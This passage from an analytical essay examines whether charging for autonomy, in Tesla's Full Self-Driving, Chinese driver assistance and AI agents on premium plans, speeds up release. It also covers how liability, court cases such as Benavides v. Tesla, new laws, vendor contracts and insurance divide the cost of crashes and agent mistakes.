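Some of the cars that Tesla sold with this option will never drive themselves as built. In April 2026 Musk said that cars with Hardware 3, an older Tesla computer, "simply do not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, because they have an eighth of the memory bandwidth of the next version. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reports that Tesla was offering these owners a discounted trade-in, or an upgrade that replaces the computer and every camera. Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) points out that on the October call Tesla skipped a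 question about the upgrades, although it was among the five that shareholders had backed most strongly.

The Cybercab may repeat the pattern. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) reported in October that customers might receive the car by the end of the year but wouldn't be able to use it.

This is strong evidence that the prospect of autonomy brings sales forward, but little evidence that it speeds up deployment. An upfront sale may even delay it, because once a customer has paid, the vendor earns nothing more from that customer by delivering the feature. A subscription creates more pressure to deliver, but only if the customer is still waiting for something. Tesla's current subscribers pay for the supervised system, which they already have.

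### What Musk's pay award rewards

Musk has a personal reason to want more subscriptions. Shareholders approved his 2025 pay award with about 77% of the vote, not counting abstentions. He earns each of its twelve blocks of about 35 million shares when Tesla reaches a certain market value and he has met a certain number of operational milestones. One of the twelve milestones is 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving. If he met it and Tesla's market value reached $2 trillion, he would earn the first block, worth roughly $8 billion after subtracting what the shares were worth on the day of the grant.

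Under the definitions in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), Tesla must average 10 million subscriptions over three months, and the system only has to provide "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions". It doesn't have to work unsupervised. The definitions also set no minimum price, so a $10 monthly subscription would count as much as a $99 one.

The milestone therefore rewards Tesla for getting the supervised system to as many drivers as possible, in more countries or at a lower price, but does very little to reward removing the need for a driver. If Tesla kept adding subscriptions at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, it would reach 10 million in late 2034, about a year before the award expires. If subscriptions kept growing by 67% a year, it would reach 10 million in early 2030.

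Another milestone does reward unsupervised driving, because it requires a million robotaxis in commercial operation with no human driver. Musk could earn most of the award without either milestone, since the first block requires any one of the twelve and only the last block requires all of them. But eight of the others are earnings targets that start at $50 billion a year, and Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was only $22.4 billion, so the product milestones probably look closer.

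None of the award's twelve milestones measures safety. From September 2028, Musk can earn blocks on market value alone if laws or regulators substantially hinder Tesla in reaching one of its newer product goals. This exception covers only events outside Tesla's control, so a delay that Tesla chose out of caution would count against him, while the same delay imposed by a regulator might not.

Some investors complained that autonomy was coming too slowly. SHARE (2025), a Canadian group that works with institutional investors, published a letter urging shareholders to reject the award. SHARE argued, among other things, that the board's efforts to keep Musk had delayed progress on full self-driving.

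### Late against the promises

Musk has promised unsupervised driving in one form or another since 2016. Customers still don't have it, so revenue and pay have not been enough to force a release.

| Target date | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Full autonomy | Missed |
| 2020 | A million robotaxis | Missed |
| June 2025 | Unsupervised driving | Taxi rides in Austin with a safety driver |
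| End of 2025 | Unsupervised use of personal cars | Missed |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unsupervised use of customers' cars, one area at a time | Postponed in October 2026 |
| Second quarter of 2027 | Unsupervised use of customers' cars that join Tesla's taxi fleet | Pending |

The end-of-2025 promise comes from an earnings call at which a Tesla executive described the change as "just a software update away" (InsideEVs, 2025).

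Tesla's latest promise is much smaller than its earlier ones. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that owners will be able to add their cars to Robotaxi, Tesla's driverless taxi service, but the cars will drive unsupervised only where that service already runs. Robotaxi runs in six American metropolitan areas, mostly in small parts of each, and largely avoids highways.

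Musk gave two reasons for the delay in April. The first was that Tesla has to confirm that each area is safe, because intersections, road markings and weather differ. The second was that it made no sense to release the system on a large scale while Tesla had "major architectural improvements" coming that would make it significantly safer. Electrek objected that software always has improvements coming, so this rule would postpone release for ever. That is a fair criticism of the rule as Musk put it, but waiting is sensible if a large gain in safety is only months away. However, outsiders can't check how large the gain is. Musk had said that version 12 in 2023 and version 14 in 2025 would far exceed human safety, and by Electrek's account neither did.

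Tesla may have missed its deadlines because it resisted the financial incentive to release early, or because the product didn't work, and outsiders can't tell which. The delays show how optimistic Tesla's promises were, but Tesla could easily have released the product later than promised and still before there was good evidence that it was safe.

Tesla released unsupervised driving on a small scale. It began unsupervised taxi rides in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026). At mid-year, roughly 40 vehicles were carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel in those two cities and Austin, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s self-driving software is selling faster than ever*. A company that cared only about reaching the market first would probably have gone faster. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the taxis still have safety drivers, which Lambert attributes to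 Tesla's reluctance to give California the data it requires for anything above Level 2. If he is right, Tesla gave up some unsupervised driving to avoid disclosure, a motive that has little to do with revenue or caution.

The supervised product could speed up the unsupervised one in one way, by supplying driving data. In January 2026 Musk said that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of driving data before it could safely remove the driver, and by April the fleet was close to that. Customers drove most of those miles, and every new subscriber adds more, so a paid supervised tier gets Tesla to its own threshold sooner. But the threshold is a doubtful measure of readiness, because a supervised mile tests the software and the driver together. If a driver brakes before the car hits something, the mile ends safely, though the software alone might have crashed. The number of times drivers had to step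 in would be a better measure than the number of miles.

### China, where the charge disappeared

China offers a rough comparison. On 10 February 2025 BYD, its largest electric carmaker, stopped charging extra for its God's Eye driving assistant and put it in more than 20 models. The cheapest was the Seagull, at under $10,000 (Lim, 2025, *BYD expands ‘God’s Eye’ intelligent driving into its entry level cars*). Even the Seagull's version can overtake and take exits on highways by itself while the driver watches. BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, predicted that such systems would become as indispensable as seat belts and airbags within a few years (Argus Media, 2025, *China’s BYD to add DeepSeek AI to its affordable EVs*). Shares in rival carmakers fell sharply the next day.

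BYD still charges for some autonomy. According to newmobility.news' *BYD to equip all its cars with ‘God’s Eye’ advanced driver aid* (2025), God's Eye has three versions, and BYD keeps driving on city streets for the higher ones, so a buyer who wants it has to buy a more expensive car. In its old line-up, Tesla also charged most for city driving, but it charged extra for automatic lane changes too, while BYD includes automatic overtaking even in the Seagull.

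Driving assistance has since become very common in China. Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* reports that in 2026, 70% of new passenger cars had a system that both steers and controls speed, and more than 30% had one that follows a route, as God's Eye does on highways. China buys roughly 20 million passenger cars a year, so 30% would be about 6 million cars a year. Tesla has 1.74 million active subscriptions worldwide after ten years of selling its software.

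The comparison isn't quite fair to Tesla. Its system handles city streets, which many of the Chinese systems don't, and the Chinese figures include every car that has the feature, even if nobody uses it. Tesla also sells far fewer cars. And Chinese carmakers were already fitting these systems to many models before February 2025, so BYD's decision can't explain the whole 70%. Still, competition for car buyers seems to spread supervised driving at least as well as a premium does, so it is hard to argue that a premium is needed for it to spread quickly.

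If buyers expect the feature as standard, a carmaker without it loses the sale of the whole car, and the profit on a car can be far more than a few months of subscription fees. A vendor that gives autonomy away can therefore be in as much of a hurry as one that charges for it, so Askell and colleagues' argument about racing applies even without an autonomy premium.

Regulators issued safety rules well after the cars reached the market. On 29 March 2025, seven weeks after BYD's announcement, three university students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said its driving assistant had been on until seconds before the impact. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise these systems as autonomous driving or test unfinished software on customers.

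The ministry followed this with a binding standard. Its September 2025 draft stated that Level 2 systems are not autonomous driving systems. Li (2025), in *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*, reports that the ministry wanted to curb marketing terms such as "zero takeover". A second consultation, in April 2026, added measures against misuse, according to China Daily. The final version, published in July, covers areas including data recording, how the system communicates with the driver, and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026).

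The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, almost 23 months after BYD's announcement and 21 months after the crash. By then, most new cars sold in China will have come with the technology for at least a year. If early deployment means deployment before safety rules exist, China had a great deal of it with hardly any premium.

But all of this was supervised driving. China is moving more slowly on cars that let the driver look away. TechNode reports that the country's first mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. In October 2026 Volkswagen had a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei but not to sell them, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026). Free bundling spread supervised driving very widely, but neither it nor ten years of Tesla's premium has made the next level common in private cars. Technology and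 regulators seem to matter more at that step than pricing does.

### Agents for the most expensive plans first

Software vendors can release an agent without a regulator's approval, so their pricing should have a clearer effect on timing. Several have released a new agent first to customers on their most expensive plan.

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser for tasks such as ordering groceries. Only American subscribers to OpenAI's $200-a-month Pro plan could use it. OpenAI said it was starting small to keep the rollout safe and gradual, and that it would extend Operator to cheaper plans once it was confident the agent was safe and usable at scale. Google released its own browser agent, Project Mariner, in a similar way. It gave Mariner to a group of trusted testers in December 2024, then to American subscribers to its $250-a-month Ultra plan in May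 2025. Google's emphasis was more commercial, since it sold Ultra as the plan with the highest limits and the newest features.

A high price could work as a staged release. It keeps the number of users small, so a serious fault in the agent does less damage before the vendor finds it. People who pay $200 a month may also be more experienced than average. But willingness to pay is a crude guide to how careful someone is, and the fee won't deter a fraudster who expects to make thousands from an agent.

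A high price could equally be a way to ration scarce computing power or to sell expensive plans. The time each agent took to reach a $20 plan helps distinguish these explanations. If safety was the reason for the high price, agents that take actions should have taken longer than agents that only read.

| Agent | What it does | First paid plan | Reached a $20 plan | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | Reads web pages and writes a report | Pro, February 2025 | February 2025 | About 3 weeks |
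| OpenAI Codex, cloud version | Writes and tests code in a sandbox | Pro and business plans, May 2025 | June 2025 | Under 3 weeks |
| OpenAI Operator, then ChatGPT agent | Acts on websites | Pro, January 2025 | July 2025 | About 6 months |
| Google Mariner, then Chrome's auto browse | Acts on websites | Ultra, May 2025 | January 2026 | About 8 months |

The order of the delays fits the safety explanation quite well. The two agents that could click and buy things on other people's websites took months to expand beyond their first plan, while the one that read web pages and the one that worked in a sandbox took weeks. OpenAI's stated reasons fit too, since it said deep research needed a lot of computing power but discussed safety with Operator. Anthropic's auto mode falls in between, at about eight weeks from its first plan to Pro.

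Four agents are a small sample, though, and other explanations fit too. Browser agents were slow and unreliable in early 2025, so OpenAI may have been waiting for a product that ordinary subscribers would like. The agent that reached the $20 plan in July was a different, more capable product that combined Operator with deep research. Google likewise replaced a research prototype with a feature of its browser.

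The July launch is the best evidence against treating price as a safety measure. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry under its own risk framework, which meant adding safeguards. It then released the agent to Pro and Plus subscribers within days of each other. If OpenAI had relied on a high price to contain risk, this was the time to restrict the agent to Pro. Instead, it gave Pro subscribers 400 requests a month and Plus subscribers 40, which looks like rationing.

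So high prices probably gave OpenAI a smaller group to learn from, and it seems to have used the time. But the prices don't show that it held anything back. Without a $200 plan, OpenAI might have waited until it could offer Operator to everyone, in which case the premium brought a browser agent to market about six months early for a small group. Or it might have run a free trial with a few thousand testers, in which case the premium made little difference to the date and mainly decided who went first.

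### Access by selection

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model by intended use rather than by price. It had found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier models, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which were to use the model to secure their own software. Ordinary subscribers couldn't get access by paying more, and Anthropic couldn't have used a higher price to select customers by how they would use the model.

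The restriction had some basis. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find flaws had improved in practice.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic widened access after adding a protection against the danger that had justified the restriction. With Operator, outsiders can't tell what would have counted as safe enough for wider release.

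Anthropic gave up about two months of public sales, so the revenue did not force an immediate release. The public waited less time for a model Anthropic considered dangerous than Google's $20 subscribers waited for a browser agent, which suggests that the length of a wait is a poor measure of a vendor's caution.

Mythos is an imperfect counterexample, because Anthropic restricted it for what it could do and not for how little supervision it needed. But a vendor could release autonomy the same way, for instance by offering unattended runs first to companies on any plan that agree to log every action and report every failure. Anthropic did something a little like this when it released auto mode first to teams with an administrator.

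### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to compare vendors that charge for autonomy with vendors that don't, and look at how safe each system was at release. Release dates alone aren't enough, because a better engineering team will release sooner regardless of price.

For cars, the ideal record would list each system's serious errors per million miles at launch, whether the maker charged for it separately, and who was responsible for crashes. If the early-release view is right, makers that charge should launch with higher error rates than makers that don't. If the reliability view is right, their error rates should be lower. If the liability view is right, makers that face the same legal responsibility should have similar error rates, whether or not they charge.

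Comparing one company before and after a pricing change would be a cleaner test, since its engineers and customers stay largely the same. BYD stopped charging for driver assistance in February 2025, and Tesla stopped selling Full Self-Driving outright a year later, leaving only the subscription. If Tesla has released new versions faster since then, and drivers have had to step in more often just after each release, the switch to subscriptions is a plausible cause. A software vendor could run the experiment itself by randomly offering customers a cheap or expensive plan for the same agent and publishing the failure rates.

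Very little of this information is public. Electrek notes that Tesla has never published peer-reviewed safety data for its system, while Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has published data showing 85% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also earns money from autonomy, but it can't collect a fare until a car is ready to carry someone. Starting in January 2027, the data recording that China's new standard requires could provide records from cars whose owners paid no separate fee, if the ministry lets researchers see them.

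## Who pays when paid-for autonomy causes harm?

Much of the blame for a crash moves from the driver to the carmaker between Level 2 and Level 3 automation. If fear of paying for accidents influences what carmakers sell, the effect should be clearest here. Three large carmakers have recently backed away from Level 3.

### Why carmakers withdrew eyes-off systems

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell an eyes-off system in the United States. Drive Pilot arrived in late 2023 on the S-Class and the electric EQS and cost $2,500 a year, roughly twice what Tesla charges for supervised driving. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and where the car could read the lane markings. In January 2026 Mercedes paused it and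 switched to MB.Drive Assist Pro, which handles city streets but requires the driver to keep watching.

BMW is dropping its own eyes-off system, Personal Pilot, from the updated 7 Series this year, according to S&P Global. BMW's newer system, which the driver must supervise, allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h and costs far less. Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025.

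None of the three companies gave liability as its main reason. BMW's head of research and development said in March 2026 that demand was too weak to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis cited cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited interest from customers. A Mercedes spokesman said the company didn't want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers. These statements are limited evidence of the companies' motives, however, because companies have good reasons not to say publicly that they fear lawsuits.

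The timing is better evidence, because Mercedes accepted responsibility for Drive Pilot's driving at launch and had much the same responsibility when it paused the system. By then, Mercedes had a supervised system that could do far more. It had also ended its contract with Luminar, which made Drive Pilot's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), because Luminar failed to meet the terms.

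A rough calculation also suggests that ordinary damages weren't the main problem. The crash figures that Dawid and Muehlheusser used for American cars work out at about $2,900 per car per year. If an owner did 5% of their driving with Drive Pilot, and it crashed as often as a person does, Mercedes would expect to pay about $145 a year, or 6% of the subscription fee. The 5% is a guess, and a single jury award could be many times the average. But even five times the expected cost would be less than a third of the fee.

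Liability may have mattered more through its effect on hardware. If the driver may not be watching, the car has to stay under control when a part fails. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes could raise its new supervised system to Level 3 mainly by adding backup systems for steering, braking and power. Backups like these helped make the first eyes-off systems expensive, at €6,000 to €7,000 by S&P Global's estimate. Liability doesn't account for all of that cost, because a careful company would fit backups even if nobody could sue it.

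Supervised systems are also easier to get approved than Level 3 systems, because the driver remains responsible. International rules now allow Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to adopt them, and S&P Global names only Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany as examples of countries that have. American carmakers need permission state by state.

The best explanation seems to be that Level 3 added a legal burden to a product that was already poor value. Drivers paid a lot to look away only in slow traffic on sunny days. A supervised system is useful on many more roads, and the driver keeps most of the risk.

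### General Motors' plan for 2028

Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, describes an eyes-off highway system that General Motors will introduce on an electric Cadillac and then extend to its best-selling SUVs and pickups. Earlier reports put the mapped network at about 600,000 miles of North American road, although only a few states currently allow drivers to look away. GM expects drivers to pay for the system but hasn't announced a price.

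Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, rejects the Level 3 label. He distinguishes systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that don't, and says GM means to build the second kind. When a Level 3 car crashes just after alerting the driver to take over, the manufacturer can argue that the driver responded too slowly. GM would lose most of that argument if its system never relied on a quick response, so it would be accepting more liability risk than Mercedes did.

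GM wound down Cruise, its robotaxi business, in late 2024 after an incident involving one of the cars. It is now trying again, which suggests that liability doesn't keep a carmaker out of eyes-off driving when the product is valuable enough. Mercedes is also developing a Level 3 system that will work at up to 81 mph, twice the limit of its earlier Drive Pilot.

GM has only announced a plan so far. Its test vehicles have covered more than five million miles, but the company could still narrow the system before 2028 or write terms that leave more of the risk with the owner. The price and the terms will be much better evidence of who will bear the risk than the announcement is.

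### How a Florida jury divided the blame

A carmaker may also have to pay for a crash at Level 2 if its system was defective or its warnings were inadequate. The most important American case is *Benavides v. Tesla*.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

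In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% to Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for the Benavides estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million.

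The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- a limit that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that kind of road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

Two of these concern supervision. The lawyers argued that a company selling supervised driving must tell drivers to watch the road and also take steps to make sure they do. If courts accept this, lenient safeguards become expensive, which weakens the incentive that worries proponents of the early-release view.

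Tesla's supporters say this asks too much. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that these features were not standard in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by what was technically possible when the company made it. They add that braking for obstacles outside the lane can make a car stop for things that aren't there, which could cause a rear-end crash. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features.

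The point about the accelerator is a strong reply to the claim about braking but a weaker one to the claim about where Autopilot should work. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might not have felt safe enough to look for his phone.

The Chamber also argues that such verdicts act as an "innovation tax", because Tesla faced the claim only after adding a technology that other cars lacked. Dawid and Muehlheusser's model partly supports this, since more liability delays a launch in it. But the victims' lawyers weren't asking for less technology, and Tesla could have met two of their three demands while still selling Autopilot. Those two would have changed when drivers could use it and how closely the car monitored them.

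### What Tesla may end up paying

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending.

Much of the dispute is about the punitive damages. Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to the trial court that Florida law doesn't allow any. If it does, Tesla argued, state law caps them at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, and the US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that share. The result determines whether Tesla pays much more or much less than the victims' losses.

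| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | As a share of the victims' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | 0% |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | 33% |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $85 million | 66% |
| Punitive damages of three times Tesla's share | $170 million | 132% |
| Verdict stands | $243 million | 188% |

These figures assume the $129 million stands. Tesla also asked the court to cut the total to $69 million, which would reduce its share to about $23 million.

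The last column resembles the liability share in the earlier model, but it covers only one crash. If a vendor pays 188% of the losses after one crash in ten, and nothing after nine others that each did as much harm, its overall share is about 19%. Punitive damages can therefore make up for cases that never reach court, but they do so erratically, and a company can't easily plan for an award that might be nothing or $200 million.

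The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that supports free enterprise, argues in its brief (2026) that punitive damages are unavailable when a manufacturer follows industry standards, takes steps to reduce the risk, or sells to someone who turns out to be mainly at fault. It relies partly on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida state appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash.

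The rule about industry standards would protect a company from punitive damages if it matched its rivals, because carmakers largely decide among themselves what is standard. The threat of those damages would then give the company no reason to adopt a better safeguard first. The rule about fault would apply even more broadly, because a driver who has promised to watch the road will usually be mainly to blame for a Level 2 crash.

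The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can refile it.

The verdict is large for a single crash but small for Tesla, which took in about $249 million a day in the first quarter of 2026. One loss of this size won't change how Tesla designs its cars, but dozens might, and Electrek (2026) reports that dozens of similar cases are pending.

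### The cases that settle

Most of these cases end without a verdict. In February 2023, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in California when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. His family sued, and Tesla settled before trial on confidential terms (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

In May 2025 the judge in the Mendoza case ruled that the family could pursue a claim that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do. He found the name "plausibly misleading" and said the family could sue over statements by Elon Musk, such as one that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

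Claims like this connect liability to the premium more directly than design claims do. A company that charges for autonomy wants buyers to believe the system is highly capable. If a driver believes it and stops watching, the company's marketing becomes evidence against it. Overselling a supervised system can therefore bring in subscribers but raise the cost of later crashes. Musk's statements were part of the evidence in *Benavides* too, and Tesla complained that they had prejudiced the jury.

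Tesla has also settled a lawsuit over the first known pedestrian death linked to its automation. In 2023 a Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit Johna Story, 71, who had left her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around a crash caused by sun glare. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. The settlement amount is also secret.

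The crash led to a federal investigation into whether the system detects when its cameras can't see properly. In 2026 regulators moved the investigation, which Electrek says covers 3.2 million vehicles, to the stage before a possible recall. A recall could cost Tesla far more than one settlement, and Tesla couldn't keep it confidential.

A secret settlement still costs the vendor money, so it can encourage the vendor to be careful. But buyers, investors and insurers can't see the amount, so they learn little about how dangerous the product is. In the earlier model, secrecy doesn't change the vendor's liability share, but it limits the fraction of risk that buyers foresee.

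In October 2023, a California state jury found for Tesla in a case over a fatal Autopilot crash. Lambert therefore overstates the pattern by describing *Benavides*, a case over another fatal Autopilot crash, as the one time Tesla didn't settle and "lost badly". But Tesla did turn down a $60 million settlement in *Benavides*, and it would now do better than that offer only if the appeals court removed nearly all of the punitive damages, cut the compensation sharply or reversed the verdict.

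### Three laws that could move the boundary

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply safety updates, and can't exclude that liability by contract.

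European law would divide liability for a crash like McGee's differently. When a defect and another person's mistake both contribute, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover some of it from the other person. In *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed all $129 million in compensation instead of a third. But the directive provides only for compensation, so Tesla would not have owed the additional $200 million in punitive damages. European courts also tend to award much less for the same injury. A European carmaker is therefore liable for a larger share of the damages, but the total is smaller and more predictable.

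The directive also helps victims get evidence. A court can order a company to disclose what it knows and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This could matter in cases like the one in Florida, where the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

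The directive changes less for coding agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used purely for work are excluded. A company whose agent deletes its customer database therefore can't claim under the directive. A patient whose medical records leak can't either, because a breach of privacy isn't enough by itself. The vendor's liability for such harm still depends mostly on contracts and other laws.

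Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 distinguishes more clearly between supervised and self-driving cars. Once the government has authorised a car as self-driving, a named company is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the feature is on, though they must take over when the car properly signals them to. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

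The British Act doesn't shift liability for a supervised system, but it restricts how companies can advertise one. It makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could lead drivers to think it can drive itself safely when the government hasn't authorised it to do so. The ban addresses the problem in the Mendoza case before a crash happens, and it doesn't require a dead driver's family to prove that he believed the advertising.

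Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly to blame. The law applies to both vendors and their customers, but it doesn't specify which of them should pay.

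### What software contracts transfer

No standard defines when the vendor of a software agent becomes responsible for what the agent does, so vendors and customers mostly settle this by contract. The table gives four vendors' published standard terms as of 2025. Vendors revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own, so the table is not a guide to any current contract.

| Vendor and customer | Limit on what the vendor pays | Protection against other people's claims |
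|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, individuals | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None |
| Anthropic, businesses | Twelve months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
| OpenAI, individuals | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is more | None |
| OpenAI, businesses | Twelve months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
| Salesforce, businesses | Twelve months' fees | Intellectual property claims |
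| Microsoft, businesses | Twelve months' fees | Intellectual property claims |

Anthropic and OpenAI also supplied their services largely "as is", without promising that an agent's work would be correct. Salesforce and Microsoft promised somewhat more, broadly that the service would work as their documentation described, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent won't make an expensive mistake.

The liability limit rose only in proportion to the subscription price. At today's prices, a limit of six months' fees would be $120 on Anthropic's Pro plan and $1,200 on Ultra. If an agent destroyed $5,000 worth of work, the Pro subscriber could recover at most 2.4% of the loss and the Ultra subscriber 24%. Both would also have to show that Anthropic was legally responsible, which is difficult when the service is provided "as is".

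The same holds for businesses. A company that spends $200 a month on each of 100 developers pays $240,000 a year, which would be the most it could recover. If an unattended agent took down a system that earned the company $1 million a day, that amount would cover less than six hours of lost earnings.

Business customers did get protection against intellectual property claims. If somebody sued a customer because the agent's code infringed their copyright, the vendor would defend the case and pay, subject to conditions. This shifted risk to the vendor, but it had little to do with autonomy, because the code might infringe a copyright whether or not a developer approved each command. Customers still bore the risks that grow when nobody is watching the agent, such as deleted files and leaked passwords.

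In 2025, paying a higher price shifted almost none of the risk of autonomy to the vendor. A customer who stopped approving an agent's actions took on more risk, while the vendor's liability limit stayed the same. In a tier that did transfer risk, the vendor might pay for damage up to a stated sum whenever its automated check had allowed a destructive action. The vendor would then have a direct financial reason to improve the check, and customers could judge from the price how confident the vendor was in it.

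### Chinese carmakers that sell the cover

Some Chinese carmakers have already agreed to pay for certain accidents involving their automated driving features. In 2025 Xpeng offered owners a service for 239 yuan a year (about $33) that paid up to 1 million yuan after an accident involving its driving assistant. One full payment would equal a year's fees from about 4,200 customers. In July 2025 BYD promised to cover losses in China when its automatic parking caused an accident, at no extra charge.

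These offers are the clearest examples of a vendor selling its acceptance of the risk separately from the capability. They also indicate how confident the vendor is, because a carmaker that expected many accidents would have to charge more or limit the cover. But their effect on safety depends on who ultimately bears the loss. If the carmaker passes the risk to an insurer for a fixed fee, it has little more reason to prevent accidents than it had before the offer.

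BYD's promise is also easier to make than it sounds. Cars park slowly, so most of the damage will be to paint and bumpers. A similar promise for motorway driving would expose the company to deaths and serious injuries.

### When insurance makes vendors more careful

Insurance gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents, but it also weakens the insured company's reason to prevent them, which economists call moral hazard. In the base case of the earlier model, for example, the vendor spent $48 million on safety, partly because it expected to pay a tenth of the harm itself. If it fully insures that tenth at a premium that doesn't depend on how safe its product is, its only remaining reason to spend is its customers' caution. Its safety spending then falls to about $37 million, and total harm rises from $206 million to about $272 million.

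If the insurer can observe the vendor's safety and sets the premium to match, spending returns to $48 million, the same as without insurance. The insurer can make the vendor more careful than that only by correcting some other mistake.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets out which company mistakes insurers can correct: ignoring harm too large for the company to pay for, being overconfident, giving in to pressure from competitors, and hoping for a government rescue. Insurers can do this by charging riskier companies more, making them pay the first part of each loss, monitoring them, or refusing to cover them until they adopt better practices. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules.

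Insurers don't always reduce harm. Trout describes some that set prices too low to win business, or encouraged customers to fill in checklists that did little for safety. Whether insurance reduces harm overall depends on the kind of risk, the customer and the competition among insurers.

Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hit outsiders. He expects much less benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because vendors already lose sales over these. For AI, he favours a narrow legal requirement that the leading developers insure against catastrophic harm, ideally through a mutual insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns, because the company would still bear the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would presumably benefit from more demand for such cover, though it did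 not fund the research.

The proposal fits the case the earlier model handled worst. A company worth $50 billion could pay at most 5% of the damages from a $1 trillion disaster. If the law required it to carry $200 billion of insurance, the company and its insurers could together pay up to 25%. The insurers would have $200 billion at stake and a strong reason to inspect the company's work. But someone would have to supply that much insurance, and no insurer has past disasters of this kind to base a price on.

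Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Meanwhile, specialists have started to sell separate cover. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London offered a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. Such a policy would do little for a company whose agent was unreliable from the start, but it encourages customers to have their agents tested before relying on them.

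Insurance exclusions may matter more than the new insurance products for businesses that let agents work unattended. A business that finds it has no cover for an agent's mistakes has to carry the risk itself, buy special cover or supervise the agent more closely. Any of these makes the cost of autonomy easier to see.

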